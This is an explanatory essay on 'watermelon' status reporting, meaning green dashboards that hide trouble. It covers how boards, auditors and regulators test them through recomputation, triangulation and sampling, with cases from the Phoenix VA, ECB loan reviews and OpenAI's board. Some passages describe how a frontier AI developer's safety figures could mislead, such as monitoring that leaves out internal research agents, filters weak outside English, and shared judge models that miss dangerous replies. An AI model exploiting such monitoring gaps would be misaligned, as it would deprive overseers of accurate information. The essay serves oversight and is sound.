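# Detecting watermelon reporting: how boards, internal auditors and regulators test a green status, and how well the tests would work in frontier AI developers

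## What is watermelon reporting, and who is in a position to test it?

Watermelon reporting is status reporting that shows green while the work is in trouble, like a watermelon that is green outside and red inside. It can occur wherever people who do the work send a short summary to people who oversee it, whether the work is a software release, a railway or a set of safety controls. Some of these reports are lies, while others come from optimism or a badly chosen measure. Whatever the cause, the overseers neglect the item that most needs their attention.

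The watermelon image was used in politics before it was used in management. The dictionary entry *watermelon*, from A Way with Words, an American radio programme about language, quotes a Globe and Mail article of 4 June 1983 in which Roberto D'Aubuisson, leader of El Salvador's far-right ARENA party, compares the Christian Democrats, whose official colour was green, to the fruit. In *watermelon*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2019) adds a 1988 Guardian article about Green parties and points to research by Barry Popik that traces the jibe about hidden communists to the 1950s.

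By the end of 2010, people were applying the joke to status reports. Microsoft's *There's No Room For Watermelons* is undated, but a reader commented on it on 6 December 2010, and its writer had picked up the line from someone else, so the phrase was already in use. An article called "Watermelon Projects" followed on 24 March 2014, according to its sequel, *Prevent Watermelon Projects*, and Diwan (2014), in *Why Dashboards Are Like Watermelons*, applied the image to rows of green dots in update meetings. In IT services, the consultant Barclay Rae, in Computer Weekly's *Watermelon SLAs*, and later BPDTS (2020), a UK government digital services body, used the word slightly differently, for service targets that a team meets while its users are unhappy. Rae mostly blamed the target, whereas the Microsoft writer blamed the team that reported.

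### Status reports, colour ratings and risk indicators

A status report describes where a piece of work stands against its plan and where it is heading. Under the UK government's guidance on project delivery, the manager of each work package reports to the project manager, who collates the reports from several packages and reports to the senior responsible owner (the official who answers for the project). Reporting continues in this way up to the level of the whole organisation.

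Most organisations sum up the state of a project, a risk or a control with a RAG rating of red, amber or green. The UK's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority, NISTA (2026), reported that 29 of the government's 189 largest and riskiest projects were green at the end of March 2026, 109 were amber, 34 were red and 17 were exempt. Green means a high likelihood of successful delivery, according to APM, the British association for project managers. Amber means that delivery looks feasible but significant issues need attention, and red means that successful delivery "appears to be unachievable", in the wording that BCIS reports. Each project's senior responsible owner rates it every quarter. NISTA publishes that self-rating unless it has supported the project or an independent review has taken place in the past six months, in which case it substitutes its own rating. The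 published totals therefore mix self-ratings with outsiders' ratings.

A single number can also be given a colour. Beasley, Branson and Hancock (2010), in *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management*, define key risk indicators as metrics that give an early signal of rising risk, and contrast them with key performance indicators, which mostly record past results. For a company that sells on credit, the debts it wrote off last quarter are a performance indicator. The financial results of its 25 largest customers are a risk indicator, because customers' financial trouble comes before their missed payments. Management sets thresholds for each risk indicator in advance, along with the action each one triggers, and those thresholds can separate the colours on a dashboard.

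This invented example shows how a red result can turn green as it is reported up to the board. An AI company has a filter that should stop at least 95% of harmful requests, and an engineer tests it with 1,000 of them. The filter stops 882 of the 900 requests in English (98%), but only 70 of the 100 in other languages (70%). The engineer considers this red because harmful requests in other languages get past the filter 30% of the time. Her team lead reports the combined rate, 952 out of 1,000 or 95.2%, and adds a line about weak results outside English. The head of the department sees that the rate is above target, marks the filter green and shortens the line to "further language work planned". The executive who prepares the board's dashboard has to fit twelve safeguards, all now marked green, into one row, and writes "Safeguards: on track". None of these statements is false, but the board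 cannot see the 70% rate for other languages.

The UK government warns in its guidance that in large, dispersed teams, several layers of reporting can distort or lose vital information, and that repeated editing on the way up causes delays and inaccuracies. It recommends shorter reporting chains, and informal channels to test the formal ones. The consultancy Protiviti, in *From Red–Amber–Green to Real Insight*, puts more of the blame on the colour itself, which reduces a complex situation to one self-reported mark. According to these accounts and Microsoft's, people report green because they fear that red will make them look incompetent, are under pressure to show progress, or are optimists.

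### Five ways a green can be false

The simplest kind of false green status is an untrue statement. For example, a manager reports that the team has fixed every serious fault when the fault log shows four still open. The statement may be a lie or an honest mistake, such as a spreadsheet error. Records that disprove it usually exist, so anyone with access to them has a good chance of catching it.

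A statement can also be true when written but out of date by the time someone reads it. The UK government asks that every report show both the date it covers and the date it was produced, and the two dates can be far apart even in a careful publication. NISTA published its ratings for 31 March 2026 on 13 July, almost fifteen weeks later. By then the government had cut the portfolio from 189 projects to about 80.

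A team can also reach green because the definition or the threshold has moved. In Microsoft's example, a team shows green for the share of its software tests that are automated by leaving out tests that people must nearly always run by hand, such as those for accessibility. To use invented numbers, if 700 of 1,000 tests are automated, the share is 70%, but leaving 250 manual tests out of the count raises it to 93% (700 of 750) without any new automation. Moving a deadline can have the same effect, which is why Protiviti counts repeated re-baselining (replacing the plan with a later one) without a clear reason among its warning signs.

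The set of projects a figure covers can also change for innocent reasons, which can raise or lower the figure. The red share of the UK portfolio rose from 15% in March 2025, according to APM, to 18% a year later. NISTA attributes the rise to changes in which projects the portfolio contains, as 42 left in that time. That may well be right, but nobody can confirm it from the two percentages alone.

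Some green statuses are accurate, current and consistently defined but still misleading, because the measure does not capture the risk. Rae's example in Computer Weekly is a computer system that is available 99.6% of the time. The other 0.4% is just under three hours in a 30-day month. Few people notice if those hours fall at night, but if they fall in the afternoon peak, when customers need the system most, the service has failed them and the target is still green.

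Finally, averaging can hide one bad part among many good ones, as it did with the filter. Counting colours has the same weakness. Three of the UK's 189 projects (the nuclear power station Sizewell C, the railway HS2 and the Dreadnought submarines) make up 1.6% of the portfolio by number but over 10% by lifetime cost, so a tally of greens and reds gives them far too little weight. Beasley and colleagues ask whether, in customer credit, all customers should count equally or big ones should count for more.

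Reviewers have five main tests for these faults. They can recompute the figure from the original records, or check whether the metric's definition has changed. They can compare leading indicators, which measure the conditions that come before harm, with lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already happened. They can trace one item down to the evidence, which practitioners call a deep dive. They can also interview staff below the managers who write the reports, which is known as a skip-level interview. The tests match the faults only roughly, and the second column below is a judgement about where to start.

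| Why the green is false | Test to start with | Test to add |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is untrue | Recomputation from original records | Skip-level interviews |
| The statement is out of date | Recomputation from today's records | Leading against lagging indicators |
| The definition or threshold has moved | Definition check | Recomputation under the old definition |
| The measure does not capture the risk | Leading against lagging indicators | Skip-level interviews |
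| An average hides one bad part | Deep dive | Recomputation part by part |

The wrong test can do harm. An auditor who recomputes the 99.6% will get 99.6%, and the misleading green status will then have an auditor's approval. Protiviti makes a similar complaint that companies too often ask internal audit to validate what managers have already reported, which reinforces the same blind spots. Any of the tests is also weaker when its evidence comes from the people who wrote the report.

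### Who can demand to see what

Many organisations divide the work of running and checking controls according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised in July 2026. Mims (2026) summarises the lines in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. Managers and operational staff form the first line, which owns the risks and runs the controls day to day. Specialist risk functions form the second, which advises, monitors and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which gives independent assurance about both, takes no management decisions and reports to the board. A watermelon report normally starts in the first line, and the second line may catch it or simply add it to the dashboard. The IIA acknowledges that not every organisation has to have an internal audit function. Without one, the board depends on the first two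 lines and any outside help it hires.

**The board.** A board has the broadest authority to question a status report but the least first-hand knowledge of the work. It is ultimately accountable for governance, according to the IIA's earlier version of the model. It can request the records behind any colour, question the manager responsible, or have internal audit or a paid outsider investigate. Protiviti suggests that boards ask how confident people are that a project will deliver, and on what evidence, instead of asking whether it is on track. That is a better question, but if the board asks only the executive who made the dashboard, the answer will come from the same source as the green status.

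The board also decides how much its internal auditors can see. BDO's *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024* notes that the 2023 consultation draft of the profession's global standards listed unrestricted access for internal audit to data, records and people among the board's responsibilities. The accounting firm Plante Moran (2024) advises board members to ask both senior management and the chief audit executive whether any limits on scope, access, authority or resources are hindering internal audit. Few boards receive a single, combined account of what the three lines have checked. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which 60% of organisations had not started on such an account or were at an early stage, and 9% had a mature one.

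**The internal auditor.** An internal auditor's access comes from a charter, a formal document that sets out the function's authority and scope. Swale Borough Council, an English local authority, compared the 2017 and 2024 professional standards for its audit committee. Under the 2017 wording, the charter authorises access to the records, personnel and physical property relevant to an audit. Under the 2024 wording, it contains a "mandate", which the board or the law may grant. In principle, an internal auditor can run all five tests, by means such as opening the logs, reading old versions of a metric's definition and interviewing junior staff. In practice, access depends on the charter and the board's willingness to enforce it, and a company can leave its most sensitive systems out of scope.

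A regulator is outside the company and can demand only what the law allows. Depending on the sector, that may be documents, data, interviews or an inspection. For AI developers, such laws are recent. Much of what a regulator sees has passed through the company first. Chartered IIA's *The three lines of defence* points out that internal audit can give regulators assurance that controls work, but internal audit is still part of the company.

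NISTA is a central government body, not a regulator, but its position is similar. Departments send it data every quarter, and their accounting officers approve the data it uses in the annual report. NISTA has also built a digital tool, the Early Warning System, that uses the existing portfolio data to flag projects at risk of turning red. The tool may well find patterns that people overlook, but it has little evidence to work with when a department has left bad news out of its return. NISTA's power to replace a self-rating after a review is the stronger check, because reviewers can examine the project themselves.

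### What a frontier AI developer would put on the dashboard

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Its safety dashboard would plausibly have five items.

Evaluation results come from tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network unaided or help a novice make a pathogen. A green status means the model stayed below the level at which the developer's safety framework (its published rules on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards) calls for stronger protection. If the developer has trained the model further since the test, the status is out of date. If the testers gave the model less time or fewer tools than a determined user would, the measure misses the risk.

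Safeguard performance is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses or a filter stops. This share is easy to average across languages, as in the invented case, or across types of attack, even though one method that works every time matters more than fifty that fail.

The share of agent activity monitored is the fraction of AI agents' activity that a person or another system reviews. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, often writing and running code. The figure depends heavily on which agents the developer counts in the total. A developer could truthfully report 99% for the sessions its customers run and leave out its own research agents, which may have far wider access to the company's systems.

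Open security findings are weaknesses that testers have reported and nobody has yet fixed. The status colour usually depends on how many serious findings have passed their deadline. A manager can turn a red status green by fixing the overdue findings, extending their deadlines, or regrading them from serious to moderate.

Incidents, the lagging item, are cases in which a model, an agent or an attacker caused harm or came close to it. A report of zero incidents needs to state how much activity the developer monitors. If it monitors 60% of agent activity, zero incidents means that nobody noticed one in that 60%, and what happened in the other 40% is unknown.

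## How much does a second source add to a green report?

A second source adds a great deal to a green report if its mistakes have different causes from the report's, and very little if they have the same causes. The invented AI company's filter stops 95.2% of harmful requests overall but only 70% of those in languages other than English. If the board asks the head of the department, it will get 95.2% again, from the same calculation. If it pays an outside tester to write new requests in Korean and Swahili and send them to the filter, it can find out that the filter is weaker outside English.

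Recomputation, interviews and the other three tests all bring in a second source, so the value of each test depends on how independent that source is of the report.

### Triangulation

In research, triangulation means testing one claim against several sources whose errors have different causes. The term comes from surveying, where surveyors locate a distant point by taking its bearing from two places. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argues that any single measurement is ambiguous, because it reflects both the thing measured and the method of measuring it. The paper compares this to looking with one eye into an Ames room, a distorted room that appears normal from one fixed point. Countless rooms of other shapes would look the same from there, and a second viewpoint rules most of them out.

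They also distinguished reliability from validity. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods that are as similar as possible, while validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. If an engineer runs the filter twice on the same 1,000 requests and gets 95.2% both times, the result is reliable, but it may still be a poor guide to how the filter performs against real attackers, who choose their own requests.

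Campbell and Fiske reviewed older studies and found that the method of measurement often affected the results more than the thing being measured did. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty and other traits, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Their ratings for courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, but their ratings for courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13 with the courtesy scores on the test. The most likely explanation is that the children were mostly recording whether they thought well of a classmate. Similarly, if one executive colours twelve safeguards on a dashboard, all twelve greens may reflect a single favourable opinion.

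Another of their examples, closer to status reporting, is Campbell's comparison of submarine officers' ratings of their own leadership with their subordinates' ratings of it, on 11 aspects. The two groups' ratings of the same aspect agreed more closely than their ratings of different aspects in only one case, and the correlation there was just 0.29. So a manager and the manager's staff can give very different accounts of the same work, which is one reason to interview both.

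The officers' study does not show which group was right. When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske advise the researcher to consider whether both are inadequate, whether one of them measures something else, or whether the thing measured is really several things. The last explanation fits the filter, because its performance differs by language. A tester would correctly report 98% using only English requests and 70% using only other languages.

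In *The Research Act* (1970), the sociologist Norman Denzin later widened triangulation from the use of several methods to include several data sets, investigators and theories. Extra investigators don't replace extra data, because three reviewers who read the same incomplete incident log will all miss any incidents left out of it.

### How auditors rank evidence

In the United States, the auditors of listed companies follow rules on what makes one piece of evidence more reliable than another. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees these auditors, sets out the rules in *AS 1105*. In general, evidence is more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than only from inside, if the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else, and if it is an original document rather than a copy. Information that the company produces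 is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.

If a company reports $10 million in the bank, the best evidence is a letter that the bank sends directly to the auditor. A bank statement that the finance department forwards is weaker, because somebody could have altered it, and the department's own spreadsheet is weaker still.

Asking people, which auditors call inquiry, provides some of the weakest evidence. Under the PCAOB's rules, inquiry of company staff alone is not enough to support a conclusion that a control works. The rule makes sense even if everyone is honest, because the person who answers often prepared the figure and believes it. Most of what a board does in a meeting is inquiry, since the directors read a dashboard and question the executive who presents it. Asking that executive more questions is still inquiry, and the PCAOB warns that more evidence of the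 same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

A newer rule covers outside evidence that reaches the auditor through the company. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received and processed it, then test either whether the company changed it or the company's controls over it. PCAOB (2025) announced that the rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The rule does not bind AI developers when they write safety reports, but their boards could use it. When management forwards an outside laboratory's evaluation, the directors could ask the laboratory for its own copy and compare the two.

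If two sources conflict, the auditor must do whatever work is needed to resolve the conflict and consider what it means for the rest of the audit. For example, an auditor who finds one false bank balance should trust the other balances less. Boards seldom hold themselves to a rule this strict, and a board that hears two conflicting accounts of a safeguard could easily settle on amber as a compromise.

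The ranking has limits. PCAOB staff have pointed out that the more relevant evidence may not be the most reliable, according to CFO Dive's *How well is the opinion of your company's performance supported*. An outside laboratory's test of last spring's model is independent, but the developer's own test of the model it is about to release may be more useful. The highest-ranked kind of evidence may also not exist. A bank keeps a record of a company's cash, but usually nobody outside an AI developer keeps a full record of what the developer's internal agents did. In that case, the best evidence available is often a test the reviewer runs personally or a figure the reviewer recomputes from the developer's raw logs.

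### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. It compares how likely the evidence is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. The figures below are invented to show how much independence matters.

A hypothetical company tracks 1,000 items, such as projects or safeguards, and 20% of them are truly red. Managers report a red item as green 60% of the time. They report a sound item as green 95% of the time, because a few managers are too pessimistic. The green reports therefore cover 120 red items (60% of 200) and 760 sound ones (95% of 800). A green report lowers the chance that an item is red only slightly, from 20% to 13.6% (120 out of 880).

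Suppose a reviewer now checks every item reported green, and passes 10% of the red ones and 90% of the sound ones. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the managers' errors, 12 of the 120 red items and 684 of the 760 sound ones pass. An item that passes then has a 1.7% chance of being red (12 out of 696), and an item that fails has a 59% chance (108 out of 184).

Finally, suppose that half the time the reviewer repeats the manager's green without checking, and the other half of the time checks as well as before. The reviewer now passes 55% of the red items, which is all of the half that went unchecked and 10% of the other half, and 95% of the sound ones.

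| Items | Truly red | Sound | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Reported green | 120 | 760 | 13.6% |
| Green, and passes an independent check | 12 | 684 | 1.7% |
| Green, but fails an independent check | 108 | 76 | 59% |
| Green, and passes a check that copies half the time | 66 | 722 | 8.4% |
| Green, but fails a check that copies half the time | 54 | 38 | 59% |

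If the reviewer copies the managers' rating half the time, the risk that a confirmed green is really red rises from 1.7% to 8.4%. A check that spots red items no better than the managers do, but is fully independent of them, would leave a risk of 9.1%. Copying therefore removes nearly all the benefit of the reviewer's greater skill, which matters to a company choosing between a more expert reviewer and a more independent one.

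However much the reviewer copies the report, a failed check still means a 59% chance of red, because copying never produces a failure. It only reduces the number of failures, here from 184 to 92. So if managers may be influencing a reviewer, the board should give the reviewer's objections full weight and approvals less. A long run of approvals from such a reviewer is weak evidence that the project is really green.

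Even an independent check raises false alarms. In the example, 76 of the 184 items that failed the check are sound, and the share of false alarms grows when real trouble is rarer. If only 5% of the items were truly red, a green item that failed the check would have a 23% chance of being red. That chance is high enough to justify a closer look but too low to justify accusing anyone of hiding something.

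The report and the review are independent if, among items that are truly red, the reviewer is no more likely to pass those reported green than the others. Independent sources will still often agree, because both respond to the same facts. A company can test for independence by taking 100 past items that turned out to be red and counting how many were both reported green and passed by the reviewer. With the error rates above, the count would be about 6 for an independent reviewer and about 33 for one who copied the report half the time. A company with few known failures cannot measure this difference well, and will have to judge independence from how each source gets its information.

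### What makes two sources dependent

Shared data is the most common link between two sources and one of the hardest to see. An AI developer's security and research teams may each run an incident dashboard, with different layouts but the same underlying log. If the log leaves out the research agents, both dashboards will show zero incidents among them. A reviewer can check for a link by tracing each figure back until the two lead to the same data or to separate records.

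Sometimes the same person influences both sources. The manager who writes the status report may also draft the answers to the auditor's questions, or choose which documents the auditor receives. A milder version of this problem appeared in an assessment study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed. Staff, teammates and the people being assessed all gave ratings on 22 traits. Staff and teammates agreed most, partly because both saw the person from outside, but the staff could also see the teammates' ratings when they made their own. A reviewer can avoid this influence by writing down a judgement before looking at the report's colour.

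A shared boss can make a second source less independent, even when the data and the authors are separate. If the head of research controls the pay of both the team that builds a safeguard and the team that tests it, the testers have a reason to find that it works. When auditors rely on a company's specialist, the PCAOB's rules require them to consider whether the company could significantly affect the specialist's judgement through employment, contracts, ownership or other ties. An outside consultant who hopes for another contract is therefore not fully independent, although an outsider has more freedom to object than an employee.

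Two teams can also share a tool. Suppose an AI developer and an outside tester each collect their own harmful requests, but both use the same AI model to judge whether the replies are dangerous. If that model cannot recognise dangerous chemistry in Korean, both teams will pass the same dangerous replies. If people read a sample of the replies, at least that sample would be checked without relying on the shared model.

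Complete independence is rare, and Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. When methods can't be fully independent, they recommend varying the data sources, the observers' roles and the scoring as much as possible. They consider agreement between two clearly different methods a satisfactory minimum. For a board, adding one clearly different method is more useful than adding several reports from the same department.

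### Two safety approvals at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and four days later the company decided to rehire him. By several accounts, in the months before his dismissal a director and an executive had each checked something he had told them about safety approvals and received an answer that differed from his.

The account of the director's check comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and author of *The Optimist* (2025). An excerpt from the book drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. As *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises it, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was preparing to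 release. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. She found out by asking for the documentation, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's Firing* (2025).

The executive was Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She testified under oath in a recorded deposition, which lawyers played in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. When asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel at the time, and his account did not match Altman's (Ratnam, 2026, *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk*). Hagey's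 book appears to describe the same episode. Notes on the excerpt from the podcast Jawbreaker name the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

In the auditors' terms, Toner replaced inquiry with inspection. A committee's records show whether it has approved something, and a director needs no technical knowledge to count the approvals. Murati relied on inquiry again, but she asked Kwon, the person best placed to know what the lawyers had decided. Kwon worked for the company that Altman ran, so his confirmation would have been worth less than an outsider's, but his contradiction is harder to discount. It doesn't explain why the two accounts differed, and an honest misunderstanding between Altman and the lawyers could have had the same result.

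The evidence for the two episodes needs the same scrutiny. Several outlets have told the story of the three enhancements, but their versions appear to go back to Hagey's reporting, so they add little support. In a 2024 podcast interview, before the book came out, Toner said that Altman had given the board false information about the company's formal safety processes on multiple occasions, according to *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*. But she may also have been one of Hagey's interviewees. The episode with the lawyers has stronger support, because Murati described it under oath. However, she was a critic of Altman and also testified that he was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

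A second source helps little when nobody has made a claim to check. TBPN Digest also reports that Microsoft began testing an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's formal approval. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, did not mention it in a six-hour board meeting, and an independent director heard of it only afterwards, in a hallway. This summary is secondhand and deserves some caution. If it is right, the directors had no statement about India to verify, and could have found the breach only by reading the safety board's records regularly or talking to staff. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* quotes Toner's wider complaint that the board depended on Altman as its "main source of information about the company".

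At the trial, Altman and OpenAI responded mainly by attacking Musk's motives. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). These are fair points against Musk, but neither Toner nor Murati was a party to his suit. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle whether Altman's statements about the approvals were accurate, because the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins.

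OpenAI's fuller answer is the review it commissioned after the dismissal. OpenAI (2023) announced that two directors on the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to his dismissal, not concerns about product safety or security. They also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but too quickly and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in him.

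The finding about product safety is compatible with Toner's account, since a director can stop trusting what she hears about safety approvals without believing that the product is dangerous. The review was also a second source with some ties to the first, because the company under review paid for it, although the two directors in charge had joined the board only after the dismissal. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. The published summary does not mention the three GPT-4 enhancements, though WilmerHale may well have examined them. The joint committee's approval records would show how many of them it had approved.

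## Can the reported figure be recomputed from the original records?

By one account, Helen Toner had only three safety approvals to check against the documentation. Independent recomputation applies the same kind of check to figures based on hundreds or thousands of records. People who did not produce the figure recalculate it from the original records and compare the results.

Recomputing a figure from the original records works well for counts and calculations, provided the records still exist and the reviewer can get access to them. The test is poorly suited to opinions, which include some of the most important statements in AI developers' safety reports.

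### The procedure

Suppose an AI company's dashboard shows that engineers fixed 96% of serious security findings (480 of 500) on time last quarter. A reviewer would recompute the figure in six steps.

1. Fix the definition. Before opening any data, the reviewer writes down what counts as serious, as fixed and as on time. "Fixed" could mean that an engineer closed the ticket, or that a tester repeated the attack and failed. A reviewer who decides this afterwards may be tempted to choose whichever definition gives 96%.
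2. Get the raw records without going through the team that reported the figure. The reviewer logs in to the ticket system and exports the findings personally. If only an engineer can run the export, the reviewer watches and keeps a copy of the query, because a query that omits one category of ticket changes the answer.
3. Test whether the records are complete. The reviewer starts from a different source, such as the reports that outside testers sent in, and looks for each of their findings in the ticket system. Nobody can discover a missing finding by studying the list it is missing from.
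4. Draw a random sample, unless a computer can recheck every record. The reviewer chooses it and does not announce it in advance.
5. Recompute. For each finding in the sample, the reviewer reads the tester's report, the code change and the dates, and reaches an answer before looking at the team's.
6. Explain every difference, one record at a time.

The last step matters even when the totals agree. If the team wrongly marked ten late fixes as on time and ten on-time fixes as late, the total is still 480. The direction of the errors also matters. Careless mistakes should go both ways, so if a reviewer finds 12 errors and all 12 make the team look better, chance is a poor explanation (1 in 4,096 if each error was equally likely to go either way). The cause may still be innocent, since one faulty query can push every error in the same direction.

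### How many records to check

Auditors use discovery sampling to choose a sample large enough that they will very probably find at least one error if errors are as common as some stated rate. If a share *p* of the records is wrong, the chance that one random record is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random records are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one wrong record is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of the records are wrong, a sample of 59 gives a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or just over 95%, while a sample of 58 gives just under 95%.

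| Share of records that are wrong | Sample for a 95% chance of meeting one | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For 95% confidence, the sample size needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate. The total number of records hardly matters unless it is small, so a sample of 59 is enough for 5,000 tickets or 5 million.

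If all 59 records are correct, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the records in the system are wrong. A system with 10,000 records could still contain nearly 500 wrong ones. If one of the 59 is wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 9%. Reviewers usually then find out why that record is wrong and draw a larger sample.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the records they check. A reviewer who notices only half of the errors has a 78% chance, rather than 95%, of catching at least one in a sample of 59 records. Discovery sampling is also close to useless for finding faults that are very rare but very harmful, such as a single model theft in a year of log entries.

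### Waiting times in Phoenix

In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, investigated allegations that staff in Phoenix were hiding how long patients waited. For the interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths*, published on 28 May, investigators recalculated the waits for a statistical sample of 226 first primary care appointments from the 2013 financial year.

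The department's national data, which Phoenix had supplied, gave an average wait of 24 days for these 226 veterans, with 43% waiting longer than the department's 14-day target. The investigators found an average of 115 days, with about 84% waiting longer than the target, according to the passage quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly.

Both sets of figures describe the same patients, so an unlucky sample cannot explain the gap. Sampling error matters only when estimating waits for other patients in Phoenix. There was also a motive, because superiors had pressed schedulers to alter waiting times that counted towards staff bonuses and raises, according to Government Executive's *Inspector General Confirms Vets Waited 115 Days for Care in Phoenix* (2014).

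The test for completeness showed that many veterans waiting for an appointment were not on the electronic waiting list, which is arguably worse than the false averages. About 1,400 were on the list and another 1,700 were not, Associated Press (2014) reported. A reviewer who sampled only from the list would have missed more than half of the people waiting. The 226 cases were appointments, so they presumably left out anyone still waiting for one, and 115 days may be too low an estimate of how long new patients in Phoenix waited.

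The inspector general could also get evidence that few corporate reviewers could. According to VA OIG (2017), criminal investigators first joined the case to seize relevant employees' computers, and the evidence they gathered included the contents of 365 boxes of documents. A company's internal auditor cannot seize evidence, and needs system access before anyone suspects a problem.

The final report, VA OIG's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), followed in August. A whistleblower had alleged that 40 veterans died while waiting but supplied no list of names, so the investigators compiled a list of 3,409 patients from the electronic list, various paper lists, a hotline, Congress and the press. VA OIG described 45 patients who had experienced unacceptable lapses in care, but could not establish that delays had caused the deaths. Recomputing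 the waits had shown that the official figure was wrong, but the investigators had to read individual medical histories to learn how the waits had affected patients.

### Loan files at European banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) used recomputation on a much larger scale in 2014, before it took over supervision of the euro area's biggest banks. Banks subtract provisions, or allowances for expected losses, from the value of their loans, so a bank that is too optimistic about its borrowers appears healthier than it is. In the ECB's asset quality review, reviewers selected portfolios by risk and examined the credit files behind them.

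The ECB announced that the review cut the value of the banks' assets by €48 billion. Provisions rose by €43 billion, or 12%, and non-performing exposures (broadly, loans that borrowers are failing to repay or seem unlikely to repay in full) rose by €136 billion, or 18%.

ECB (2014) also separated the causes of the €136 billion increase, as the sixth step requires. €55 billion came from applying one definition of a non-performing loan to banks that had used different ones. The other €81 billion emerged when reviewers read the files. About 40% of the increase therefore doesn't show that any bank broke its own rules. If the ECB had published only the total, readers could have attributed the whole increase to bad reporting.

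The ECB divided the new provisions in a similar way. Reviewers found €16.4 billion in the files they read, and added €10.3 billion by projecting those findings onto similar loans they had not read. A further €16.2 billion came from provisions that banks calculate for whole groups of loans. The €10.3 billion is less certain than the €16.4 billion because it depends on the unread loans resembling the others. Choosing risky portfolios finds more errors than choosing at random, but the error rate in those portfolios is a poor guide to the rest of a bank.

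Large corrections did not always change a bank's result. Of the €48 billion, €37 billion created no capital shortfall, meaning the banks concerned still had enough of their own funds to absorb losses.

The loan review was also less clear-cut than the Phoenix one because the value of a loan, unlike the date of an appointment, depends on whether the borrower will repay. Two competent reviewers can read the same file and disagree about that. The ECB was therefore partly recomputing the banks' figures and partly replacing their judgement with that of its own reviewers.

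### METR's review of a survey at Anthropic

The evidence in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) relied much more on judgement. One section deals with the fear that an AI model able to do researchers' work could speed up fields such as weapons development, or AI itself, fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries or lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from being able to do this, and rated the risk as very low.

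Anthropic's automated tests no longer gave this argument much support. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that it matched an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who judged whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks) could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined," Anthropic reported.

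METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, started reviewing the "Risks from automated R&D" section of Anthropic's Risk Report on 6 March 2026, and a summary of its findings followed on 8 May. METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

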